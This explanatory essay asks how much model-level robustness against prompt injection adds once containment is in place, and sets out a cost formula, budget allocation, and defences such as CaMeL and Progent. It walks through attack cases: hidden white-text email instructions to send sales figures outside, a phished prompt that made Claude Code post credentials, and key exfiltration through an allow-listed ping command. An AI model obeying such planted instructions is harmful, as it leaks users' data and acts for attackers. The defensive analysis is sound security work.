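# How much model-level robustness is worth once containment is assumed

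## Two places to stop an attack: the model and the system around it

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to software tools. A user states a task in ordinary language, the model writes a request to call a tool, and the surrounding program runs the call and returns the result. The model then reads the result and picks the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find recent emails about an event, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. To carry out that one request, the agent searches the user's mail, retrieves several messages and writes to disk.

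Anyone who steers the model also controls those calls. Developers can guard against this in two places. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions even under attack, which is model-level robustness. They can also set limits outside the model on what it can reach or do, which is containment.

An office assistant will serve as the example throughout. Suppose a company gives each employee an agent that reads the employee's email, edits a shared team folder, and can send messages in the employee's name. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar email and calendar assistant. Just by sending an email, an outsider could try to make the assistant leak confidential plans, ask a coworker in the employee's name to approve something sensitive, or delete an urgent email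 before the employee reads it.

### Why an email can redirect an agent

A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbers. The sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the stranger's email and the model's own earlier output, and the model predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which make it impossible for the database to interpret the input as a command. He argues that a language model has no such boundary because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter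 uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview.

Developers tag each part of the sequence as system instructions, user request or tool output. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer a passage's source more from how it sounds than from its tag.

A developer also cannot simply forbid the agent to follow any instructions it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, points out that agents often have to pick up instructions during a task, for instance from the documentation of a tool they have never used. The office assistant likewise has to follow instructions in an email when its user asks it to "do what Maria asks in her last email".

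### Who the attacker is

In a prompt injection, a third-party attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. The user is usually the victim. For example, the attacker might pose as a supplier and send an email containing instructions for the agent. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to get past the model's refusals. An employee who wants a convincing phishing letter, for instance, might ask for it as a scene from a novel.

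Not every source separates these attacks by who the attacker is. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts by the developer who coined the term, counts an attack as prompt injection if the application joins trusted and untrusted text in one prompt, whoever wrote the untrusted part. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also use one name for hostile text from users and from third parties. Sorting by attacker is useful because the two kinds of attacker want different things. The employee already has all the access the assistant has and would gain nothing by hijacking it. A jailbreaker wants something the model itself can produce, such as instructions or working code, while the outsider wants the employee's access.

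Jailbreaks and injections therefore look different as text. Willison warns against buying a filter built for jailbreaks to stop injections. Such a filter may catch a disguised request for a napalm recipe and still pass "search my email for the latest sales figures" with a forwarding address attached. An employee could ordinarily make the second request, and it is dangerous only because an attacker wrote it.

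Some attacks come from a third party but reach the model through its user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher phished an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training a model to trust its user over a web page gives no protection against this attack, because the pasted prompt carried the user's full authority.

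### What training changes

Refusal training, used to counter jailbreaks, traditionally taught a model to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the apparent intent of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a failure of this approach in which OpenAI's o3 model refused a blunt request for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely, then answered the same question when it was phrased as an engineering problem.

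Their replacement, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the request. It has two stages. First, a model receives each prompt together with a written safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers; developers discard the unsafe answers and train the model on the rest with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it to hand. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. One grader scores safety (*s*) and another helpfulness (*h*), each from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

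*r* = *h* × *s*

A serious violation earns nothing however useful it is. A bare refusal earns little, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative earns more.

Injection resistance calls for a different lesson, about whose instructions count. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank the sources: system messages first, then the application developer, then the user, then the output of tools. Their rule starts with the set of all possible responses and works down the ranking. If *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* the set that the next source's instructions permit, then

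new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if that overlap contains anything; otherwise *B* stays as it was.

A lower-ranking instruction thus takes effect only if it is compatible with everything above it. Read literally, this rule would still allow a planted request that contradicts nothing above it. For example, "Summarise my mail" does not rule out also forwarding the sales figures, so some higher-ranking message has to prohibit the forwarding.

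To train the behaviour, Guo and colleagues write tasks that contain a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a blank for a lower-priority message. A short program can check whether the model followed the instruction. A second model, the attacker, has no safety guardrails and fills the blank. It tries an attack on the model in training and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final version several times, the program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning uses the grades to update the model. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder attacks. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Anthropic uses a related method for browsing agents, planting injections in simulated web pages and rewarding Claude for spotting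 and refusing them.

After training, the office assistant can still call the same tools with the same arguments, but it is less likely to do so at an attacker's request. Anthropic says defences of this kind shape what an agent "tends to do". Christodorescu and colleagues argue that any attempt to train a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs. This matters in security because the attacker chooses the inputs.

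The usual measure of the tendency is the attack success rate, also called the compromise rate or *q*, which is the share of attack attempts that get the model to do what the attacker wants. If 1,000 poisoned emails reach the assistant and ten of them make it try to forward the figures, *q* is 1%, whether or not any figures leave the company. The rate means little unless we know how many tries the attacker had and whether the attacks were adaptive, that is, tuned against the particular defence. Anthropic's figures for one model range from roughly 0.1% on single attempts to 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones.

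### What containment consists of

The most familiar part is the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's code runs and cannot touch anything outside. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork runs code in a virtual machine where only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder are visible, and the user's credentials stay outside. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires, so an assistant that summarises mail should be able to read the mailbox but not delete from it. Egress control blocks outgoing network connections except to approved destinations, so that data the agent has read cannot easily leave.

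A reference monitor checks every proposed action against a policy before the action runs. A single route around the monitor is enough to defeat it, so it must cover all of them, which security engineers call complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the monitor, the policy and the host operating system, but not the model, in the trusted computing base, which is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

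Information-flow control can enforce rules that permissions alone cannot express, such as "you may read the sales figures and you may write to suppliers, but the figures may not go to suppliers". It attaches labels to data, carries them along as the data moves, and blocks forbidden combinations of label and destination. This is awkward to apply to language models because they blend all their inputs. The safe assumption is that whatever the model writes carries the labels of everything it has read, so before long every message the assistant drafts counts as confidential.

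Human confirmation, where the program asks the user before a consequential step, depends on users checking each request carefully, which they don't reliably do. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can have the assistant encode data in non-printing characters, which even a careful user can miss.

Output filters are separate classifiers that block harmful requests or answers regardless of what the main model does. They don't fit neatly into either category. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count such detectors among system-level defences, while Anthropic lists classifiers with the model. A filter sits outside the main model, but it is usually a learned model too, with its own error rate.

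The design rule that ties these parts together is "assume compromise", which means the system must stay acceptably safe even when its model follows an attacker's instructions. The rule is about the consequences of a compromise and doesn't predict how often one will happen. David C asks designers to picture the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the office assistant, designers would imagine a hostile stranger with the mailbox, the folder and the send button, and remove access until the worst remaining outcome is tolerable. He also passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. An assistant that has just opened a stranger's email would lose the power to send messages as the employee. If the remaining risk is still too great, David C suggests, the job may not suit an LLM at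 all.

### One injection, stopped in two places

An employee receives an email that appears to come from a supplier. It contains an instruction, hidden below the invoice in white text on a white background, to find the latest sales figures in the shared folder and send them to an outside address. The employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

If the model's training works, the assistant reads the hidden text but does not act on it. It writes the summary without opening the figures, and may add a warning about the odd passage.

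Now suppose the training fails on the same email. The assistant opens the figures and proposes a message to the outside address. The reference monitor checks the recipient against its policy, which allows messages only to colleagues and anyone the employee has named. It finds no match, so it blocks the message and records the attempt.

ChatGPT has defences at both points. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most known attempts to make it leak secrets from a conversation fail because its safety training leads it to refuse. For the rest, a control called Safe Url detects when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

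The attacker gets no figures either way, but the company is worse off in the blocked case. The assistant is still working from the attacker's instructions and can do anything the policy permits, including overwriting files in the shared folder or misleading a colleague. This is in-boundary harm, damage done through access the agent legitimately holds. Somebody also has to read the alert, trace the email and check what else the assistant did, which is the handling cost. If the monitor had failed or the policy had been looser, the attacker would have got the figures. The escape rate is the share of compromises in which containment fails in this way.

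### The question

When an agent's containment is already in place, the added value of model-level robustness is how much expected harm and handling cost fall when a more robust but otherwise identical model replaces the current one. The extra robustness is worthwhile if that reduction justifies its cost. Comparing how well each layer would protect alone does not answer this question, because containment could be by far the stronger layer and a more robust model could still add a great deal, or almost nothing. A short formula can express the added value, which depends on how far training lowers the compromise rate, how often containment fails, and whether the model and the containment tend to fail on the same attacks.

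There are three competing views on how much model robustness adds to containment. The first is that designers should treat the model as untrusted and rely entirely on enforcement outside it for security, so extra robustness adds little that they can count on. The second is that a robust model reduces the demands on containment, because fewer compromises mean fewer alerts to review and fewer chances for the boundary to break. The third is that even perfect containment leaves some harms for the model to stop, such as misuse of access the agent needs for its job and harmful answers to the agent's own user.

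## What one layer is worth when the other is in place

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training the model mostly lowers the likelihood, and containment mostly limits the damage. To estimate how much a more robust model adds to existing containment, we have to multiply the likelihood by the damage.

The formula below does this for one company over one year. It is a simple model built for this question, not a published result, and it has six inputs:

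- *N*, the number of attack attempts that reach the agent in a year
- *q*, the compromise rate per attempt
- *c*, the escape rate per compromise
- *L_out*, the loss from one escape, including the clean-up
- *L_in*, the in-boundary harm from one contained compromise
- *R*, the cost of handling one contained compromise

Out of *N* attempts, *N* × *q* compromise the model. A share *c* of those compromises escape and cost *L_out* each. The remaining share, 1 − *c*, stay inside the boundary and cost *L_in* + *R* each. Adding the two groups gives

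expected yearly loss = *N* × *q* × [*c* × *L_out* + (1 − *c*) × (*L_in* + *R*)]

The part in square brackets is the average cost of one compromise. If better training lowers the compromise rate from *q*₁ to *q*₂ and nothing else changes, the company saves

*N* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × [*c* × *L_out* + (1 − *c*) × (*L_in* + *R*)]

With no containment, *c* is 1 and each prevented compromise saves the full *L_out*. As containment improves, the saving per prevented compromise falls linearly to a minimum of *L_in* + *R*. This assumes that an escape causes a greater loss than a contained compromise, which is the reason for having containment. Better containment therefore makes robustness worth less, but robustness becomes worthless only if containment is perfect and contained compromises cause no loss.

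### The office assistant in dollars

Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's assistants receive 10,000 poisoned emails a year. If 5% of them compromise the current model and 0.5% would compromise a more robust one, switching prevents 450 of 500 compromises. Suppose also that an escape costs $200,000, and that a contained compromise does $500 of damage and costs $50 to handle.

| Escape rate *c* | Yearly loss at *q* = 5% | Yearly loss at *q* = 0.5% | Saving |
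|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no containment) | $100,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $90,000,000 |
| 1% | $1,272,000 | $127,000 | $1,145,000 |
| 0.01% | $285,000 | $28,500 | $256,000 |
| 0 | $275,000 | $27,500 | $247,500 |

Without containment, robustness would be worth $90 million. Containment that stops 99 compromises in 100 from escaping removes almost all of that value. Cutting the escape rate another hundredfold, to 0.01%, reduces the value of robustness to $256,000, and eliminating escapes entirely lowers it by only about $9,000 more. Below an escape rate of roughly 0.27%, most of the loss comes from compromises that containment handled as designed.

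A tenfold cut in *q* cuts the total loss tenfold, whatever *c* is. A hundredfold cut in *c*, from 1% to 0.01%, reduces the loss by a factor of only about 4.5, because it doesn't reduce the losses from contained compromises. Improving either layer also lowers the dollar value of improving the other. For example, the same cut in *c* is worth about $987,000 a year with the weaker model and $99,000 with the robust one.

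A company that doesn't know its escape rate should use its probability-weighted average estimate in the formula, not its most likely one. Suppose its engineers are 90% sure that *c* is 0.01%, but see a 10% chance that an undiscovered flaw makes it 10%. The average is then about 1%, and the robust model is worth about $1.15 million a year, compared with $256,000 using the most likely estimate.

### Dividing a budget between the layers

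If the company has a fixed sum to spend on preventing escapes, it should make *q* × *c*, the probability that an attempt ends in an escape, as small as possible.

*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies a general version of this problem. An attack graph maps the steps an attacker can take towards a target. Each step has a probability of success, which the defender can lower by spending money there. In one case, the probability falls exponentially with spending, so each dollar removes the same proportion of whatever probability is left. The attacker's chance of completing a path then depends only on the total spent along it, regardless of how the money is divided among the steps.

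That result assumes a dollar does equally well at every step. If training and containment improve at different rates, *a* and *b*, then spending *x* dollars on training and *y* on containment gives

*q* × *c* = *q*₀ × *c*₀ × e^−(*ax* + *by*)

where *q*₀ and *c*₀ are the starting rates. Moving a dollar from the slower layer to the faster one always makes *ax* + *by* larger. All the money for preventing escapes should therefore go to the layer with the faster rate. Say $100,000 of training halves *q* and $100,000 of containment work cuts *c* to a quarter. A budget of $300,000 reduces escapes 64-fold if it all goes to containment, 32-fold if a third of it goes to training, and only 8-fold if training gets everything.

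Giving all the new money to containment is still compatible with defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protective layers, because the model's existing resistance stays in place. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) adopts the US nuclear regulator's version of the principle, that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". But the principle is no help in deciding where the next dollar goes. People may also want to spread money around because they misjudge the odds. Abdallah and colleagues model defenders who overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones, a common human bias, and find that they shift money from the bottleneck every attacker must pass to side routes where it does less good.

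Splitting the budget is right when each extra dollar buys a smaller *proportional* cut in risk as spending grows. Under the exponential rule, each dollar prevents fewer escapes than the one before, but the proportional cut stays the same, so the best plan puts the whole budget into one layer. For an example where splitting is better, measure spending in units of $100,000, with training reducing the compromise rate to *q*₀/(1 + *x*) and containment reducing the escape rate to *c*₀/(1 + *y*)². If the company has $400,000, putting it all into containment reduces escapes 25-fold, and an even split reduces them 27-fold. The best plan spends $100,000 on training and $300,000 on containment, which reduces them 32-fold. At that point the last dollar buys the same proportional cut in *q* as in *c*, so the company can't do better by moving money between them.

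So far the company has counted only escapes. When it counts the whole loss, training gains an advantage because it also prevents compromises that stay contained. Cutting *q* by some percentage cuts the whole loss by that percentage, whereas cutting *c* reduces only the loss that escapes add. In the office example, that added loss is 78% of the total when *c* is 1%, and 3.5% when *c* is 0.01%. At the lower escape rate, spending a dollar to cut *q* by 1% reduces the loss as much as spending it to cut *c* by nearly 29%.

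This changes the all-or-nothing rule even when both layers improve exponentially. If containment improves twice as fast per dollar as training, the company should buy containment until *c* reaches about 0.28% and then spend any remaining money on training.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) also finds that the best way to split a defence budget depends on where the valuables are. If the attacker's reward lies at only one point in a network, the best defence spends the whole budget on a single perimeter. In another example, the best defence divides the budget evenly between two links. The office assistant has valuables in two places: the sales figures, which the attacker can get only through an escape, and the shared folder, which is exposed as soon as the model is compromised.

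The best split can also depend on the attacker's strength. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a budget between detecting attacks and preventing them, in a setting where detection makes extreme losses across the financial system worse. The best plan spends something on both until the attacker's capability passes a threshold, above which it spends nothing on detection. Detection and prevention don't correspond neatly to containment and training, so the theorem isn't a reason to favour either layer here, but it is another case where dividing the budget evenly would be a mistake.

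### Why spending stops below the expected loss

These rules divide a budget without fixing its size. The standard starting point for that is Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model a firm's expected loss is the probability of an attack, times the vulnerability *v* (the chance that an attack succeeds), times the damage. The firm can't affect the probability of an attack, so they fold it into the damage and call the result *L*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the vulnerability from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the firm chooses *z* to maximise its net benefit:

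[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Even perfect security could not save more than *vL*, the loss the firm expects if it spends nothing extra, so the best *z* is always below *vL*. In practice the firm should stop well before that, at the point where one more dollar of security prevents only one more dollar of expected loss. For two families of functions *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best *z* is less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of *vL*.

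The 37% ceiling doesn't always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss, and others that approach 100% after relaxing one smoothness condition. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports later proofs that the ceiling holds whenever *S* is log-convex, meaning that each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Willemson's functions break this condition because they describe a weakness that enough money removes almost entirely, so the last dollars remove a larger share of what is left than the first. Closing off a network route might work like that, but training seems less likely to, since it lowers a rate without reaching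 zero.

For the office assistant, the expected loss with the current model is $1.27 million when *c* is 1%, which puts the 37% ceiling at about $468,000. With perfect containment, the expected loss is $275,000 and the ceiling drops to about $101,000. These ceilings are rough guides at best. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy security in small increments with no fixed cost, whereas a company choosing between two finished models makes a single yes-or-no purchase and can compare the price difference with the saving in the table. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) notes that the Gordon–Loeb model is designed for independent controls. Here the value of one control depends on the other, so containment has to be included in the expected loss before anyone calculates a ceiling for training.

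Gordon and Loeb also found that it is not always best to spend on the most vulnerable asset. In one of their two families of breach-probability functions, very vulnerable assets are so expensive to protect that the best investment is zero. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one assumed productivity of spending, this happens once vulnerability exceeds about 70%. If the same holds for language models, a model that most attacks succeed against is a poor candidate for hardening, and the money is better spent on containment.

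### What the formula hides

The formula holds *c* fixed while *q* falls. But a robust model probably stops the clumsy attacks first, and the attackers who still get through may also be better at breaking out. At worst, training prevents only compromises that containment would have stopped anyway. In the example with *c* at 1%, there would then still be five escapes a year, and the saving would drop from $1.145 million to $247,500. This is the same saving as under perfect containment, because training again reduces only in-boundary harm and handling costs. The saving for this company could therefore vary by almost $900,000 a year, depending on how strongly the two layers' failures are correlated.

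*N* isn't fixed either, because attackers respond to the defenses they find. Ebel and Mitra describe an attacker who pays for each attempt and wins a prize if any attempt succeeds. In one of their illustrations, the prize is ten times the cost of an attempt. As the defender lowers the success rate per attempt from 75%, the attacker makes more attempts until the rate reaches about 24%, then makes fewer, and gives up at about 10%. They call the spending needed to make the attacker give up the price of deterrence, and find that a defender facing such an attacker should generally spend more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends.

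Poisoned emails cost almost nothing to send, which makes deterrence harder. Azaiez and Bier (2004) argued in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* that when computer attacks are nearly free, it is more realistic to think of defences as lowering their chance of success than as raising their cost. Two layers together can still make that chance low enough to deter an attacker. Suppose an email costs the attacker one cent, and only an escape, worth $10,000, earns the attacker anything. By Ebel and Mitra's reasoning, the attacker quits once fewer than about one attempt in a million succeeds. With *c* at 0.01%, five attempts in a million succeed against the weaker model and one in two million against the robust one. The robust model would therefore end the attacks, saving the company the remaining $28,500 a year on top of the $256,000 in the table. With *c* at 1%, neither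 model would deter the attacker.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) derives a similar interaction from a different set-up. The defender can invest in finding weaknesses before an attacker does and in repairing the system faster after a compromise. The attacker gives up once the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate passes a threshold, so improving one reduces how much the defender needs of the other. Below that threshold, better discovery may provoke more effort from the attacker, though it never raises the probability of a compromise. The defender should fund each measure until its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, which can mean stopping before full deterrence. Faster repair can be worth funding even if compromises stay as frequent, because each one lasts for less time, and containment is valuable in much the same way.

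Attackers can also change *q*. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) analyses competing AI spending by a defender and an attacker, and finds that the defender's investment also raises the attacker's return on investing, because there is more defence to wear down. A compromise rate measured before attackers adapt will therefore make the robust model look better than it is.

The loss terms depend on what the company lets the agent do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Monitoring and incident response lower the probability of a breach, while access controls and containment lower the loss from each one. Where those controls lag behind, the firm gives more capable systems broader access, which raises the loss per breach. Choi finds that when potential losses are high enough, a more capable system can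 lead the firm to deploy less AI. Greater robustness could also lead a company to grant broader access. If it responds to a tenfold drop in *q* by widening the assistant's permissions until *L_in*, *L_out* and *R* are all ten times larger, its expected loss is the same as before.

Finally, expected loss is an average, which makes it a poor guide to disasters. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because a firm facing ruin will pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. The formula works as it stands for a company that could survive several $200,000 escapes a year, but a company that a single escape would ruin should care more about the chance of having any.

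### Which term each view stresses

People who would treat the model as untrusted concentrate on *c*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about the model's resistance to manipulation and wants the security argument to hold whichever model is inside, which means setting *q* to 1 in the formula. The paper also doesn't count a prohibited action as a security violation if the system blocks it before it runs, so it leaves out the handling cost. With the office assistant, the company would still lose $5.5 million a year if all 10,000 emails compromised the model and containment never failed. Designers who assume compromise therefore have to reduce *L_in* and *R* as well, through narrower permissions and cheaper review. The paper accepts that a robust model can reduce the burden on other defences, but objects to relying on one.

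That burden is *N* × *q*, the number of compromises that containment and the people behind it have to deal with. People who say a robust model reduces the load on containment emphasize this term. In the example, it falls from 500 a year to 50, and the cost of handling the compromises falls from about $25,000 to $2,500. With *c* at 1%, escapes fall from five a year to one every two years. OpenAI combines the two layers. Its link check for browsing agents stops them from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, and the company treats the check as one layer alongside training against prompt injection, monitoring and red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

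OpenAI adds that the link check can't guarantee that a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions. If an agent follows such instructions without leaking anything through a link, the damage occurs inside the boundary and counts toward *L_in*, the term stressed by those who think containment leaves some harms for the model to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude in Cowork could still damage the files in the user's chosen folder. *L_in* also includes harm from answers to the agent's own user, which cross no boundary that containment enforces.

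The $500 used for *L_in* above was arbitrary, and the floor depends heavily on it. Under perfect containment, the robust model saves $22,500 a year if in-boundary harm is zero and about $9 million if that harm averages $20,000 per compromise.

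## The view that the model should be treated as untrusted

Some security researchers would spend any additional money on containment, however well the model behaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by a group from Google, NVIDIA, the AI security company Gray Swan and several universities, makes the fullest case for this. Some of the group also worked on the earlier report by Christodorescu and colleagues, which compares building a model that is always helpful and harmless to writing software that is. The report argues that decades of security practice have shown that this is not enough.

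The group would rather hold the software around a language model to the same standard as an operating system's kernel. The kernel is the system's core, and it has to handle any request from any program safely, even a hostile program. Likewise, the software's policy must stop a forbidden action whether the cause is an attacker's email, an honest mistake or a misaligned goal in the model, while the model's resistance to prompt injection helps only against the email.

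### Why they distrust training

Learned defences have a poor record against persistent attackers. Researchers spent years hardening image classifiers against manipulated images, but attackers repeatedly got past them. Defences for language models have fared similarly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team tuned its attacks to each of twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. *Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade training that tries to separate instructions from data. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes that a 99% detection rate "is a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

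Engineers also need to be able to check a security boundary. They can read a rule such as "send messages only to colleagues and named suppliers" and test the code that enforces it against a specification. Nobody can write an equivalent specification of what a trained model will refuse after every possible input. The group therefore objects to relying on a second language model to vet the agent's actions, as many products do. *Tether* (2026) makes the same objection and offers an alternative for agents that type commands. The system runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, records its calls to the operating system, works out the command's effects, and applies a fixed policy to them.

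Developers have dealt with earlier security weaknesses by changing the system around them. Narisetty and colleagues point out that programmers did not beat SQL injection by getting better at recognising hostile queries. Browsers likewise contained cross-site scripting, in which attackers insert their own code into a web page, partly through rules about where code may come from. *Systems Problem* reviewed eleven real attacks on agents and found uncontrolled information flow in every one. In one attack, a code file contained hidden instructions for Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out in the address given to `ping`, a command that tests network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many network commands, but its developers had put `ping` on the list of safe ones. A more robust model might have ignored the instructions, but taking `ping` off the list would have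 closed that route even if the model obeyed them.

The group's last premise is about how improvements add up. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of actions that a policy *P* allows. If engineers replace *P* with a stricter policy *P′*, so that

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

then everything the old policy blocked stays blocked, as long as the meaning of the rules and the code that enforces them don't change. Retraining gives no such assurance. A new model may fall for fewer poisoned emails on average and still fall for one that its predecessor ignored. A company that changes models every few months can also keep its policy, whereas it has to measure the compromise rate afresh each time.

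### CaMeL: write the plan before reading the mail

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known system built on these lines. It extends a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model has the tools but sees only the user's request, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison describes the flaw the DeepMind team found in his design. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can replace Bob's address with their own so that the agent sends them the document.

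Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send the sales figures to Maria, whose new address is in her last email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch Maria's last email, extract the address, fetch the figures, send them to that address.
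2. An interpreter runs the program. At the second line it gives the email to the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format, here a valid email address. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it carries the email's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function. The policy looks at the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. If the address is not one the company trusts with sales figures, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee.

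Hidden text in the email can corrupt the address but can't add a line to the program. The labels also catch leaks that a sandbox would miss. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected agent can send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message once the sandbox permits outgoing mail.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with injections planted in what the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, with no successful injection of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, after two decades around application security, admits that he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's permission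 system.

Part of that loss may shrink as models become more capable, without any work on security. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a version of CaMeL for teams of agents, because the original's guarantees do not automatically carry over from one agent to the next. Their version reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, but the reduction tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

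Because the plan is a program, other software can examine it before anything runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate the plan into a set of states and use a model checker, a tool that searches every possible path through them. One of their rules reads, in effect:

always: if the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data

If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample and the planner tries again. The method may reject some safe plans because it approximates loops. Nobody can run a comparable search over everything a trained model might do.

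### Progent: rules for each tool call

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) inserts a check between an existing agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each specifying a tool and the arguments it may take, such as "send Slack messages, but only to Alice". If a call matches no rule, Progent blocks it and prompts the agent to try something else.

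A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows nothing extra, it takes effect at once. Otherwise the change needs approval. An attacker who fools the policy-writing model can therefore make it propose wider permissions, but can't widen them without approval.

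This lets Progent handle "do what Maria asks in her last email", which CaMeL's planner can't handle because the steps are in the untrusted email. Progent's first policy would only allow the assistant to find the email. After the assistant reads it, the policy-writing model would propose adding whatever tools Maria's request needs. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report little loss of useful work on either benchmark, but in Narisetty and colleagues' re-run with a much smaller model, completed tasks fell from 45% to 27%. The original figures assume a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions. Without updates, the first policy cut AgentDojo attack success to 2.5%.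 When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) stresses that these guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. A check on tool calls also can't detect what happens inside a script that the agent writes and runs. *Kairos* (2026) therefore moves the monitor to the edge of the agent's isolated environment, which the effects of both scripts and tool calls must cross.

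### Six designs that give up generality

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

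| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a malicious file counted as an invoice |
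| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted results only by variable name | Corrupt a value, such as Bob's address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change the text that the program sends |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

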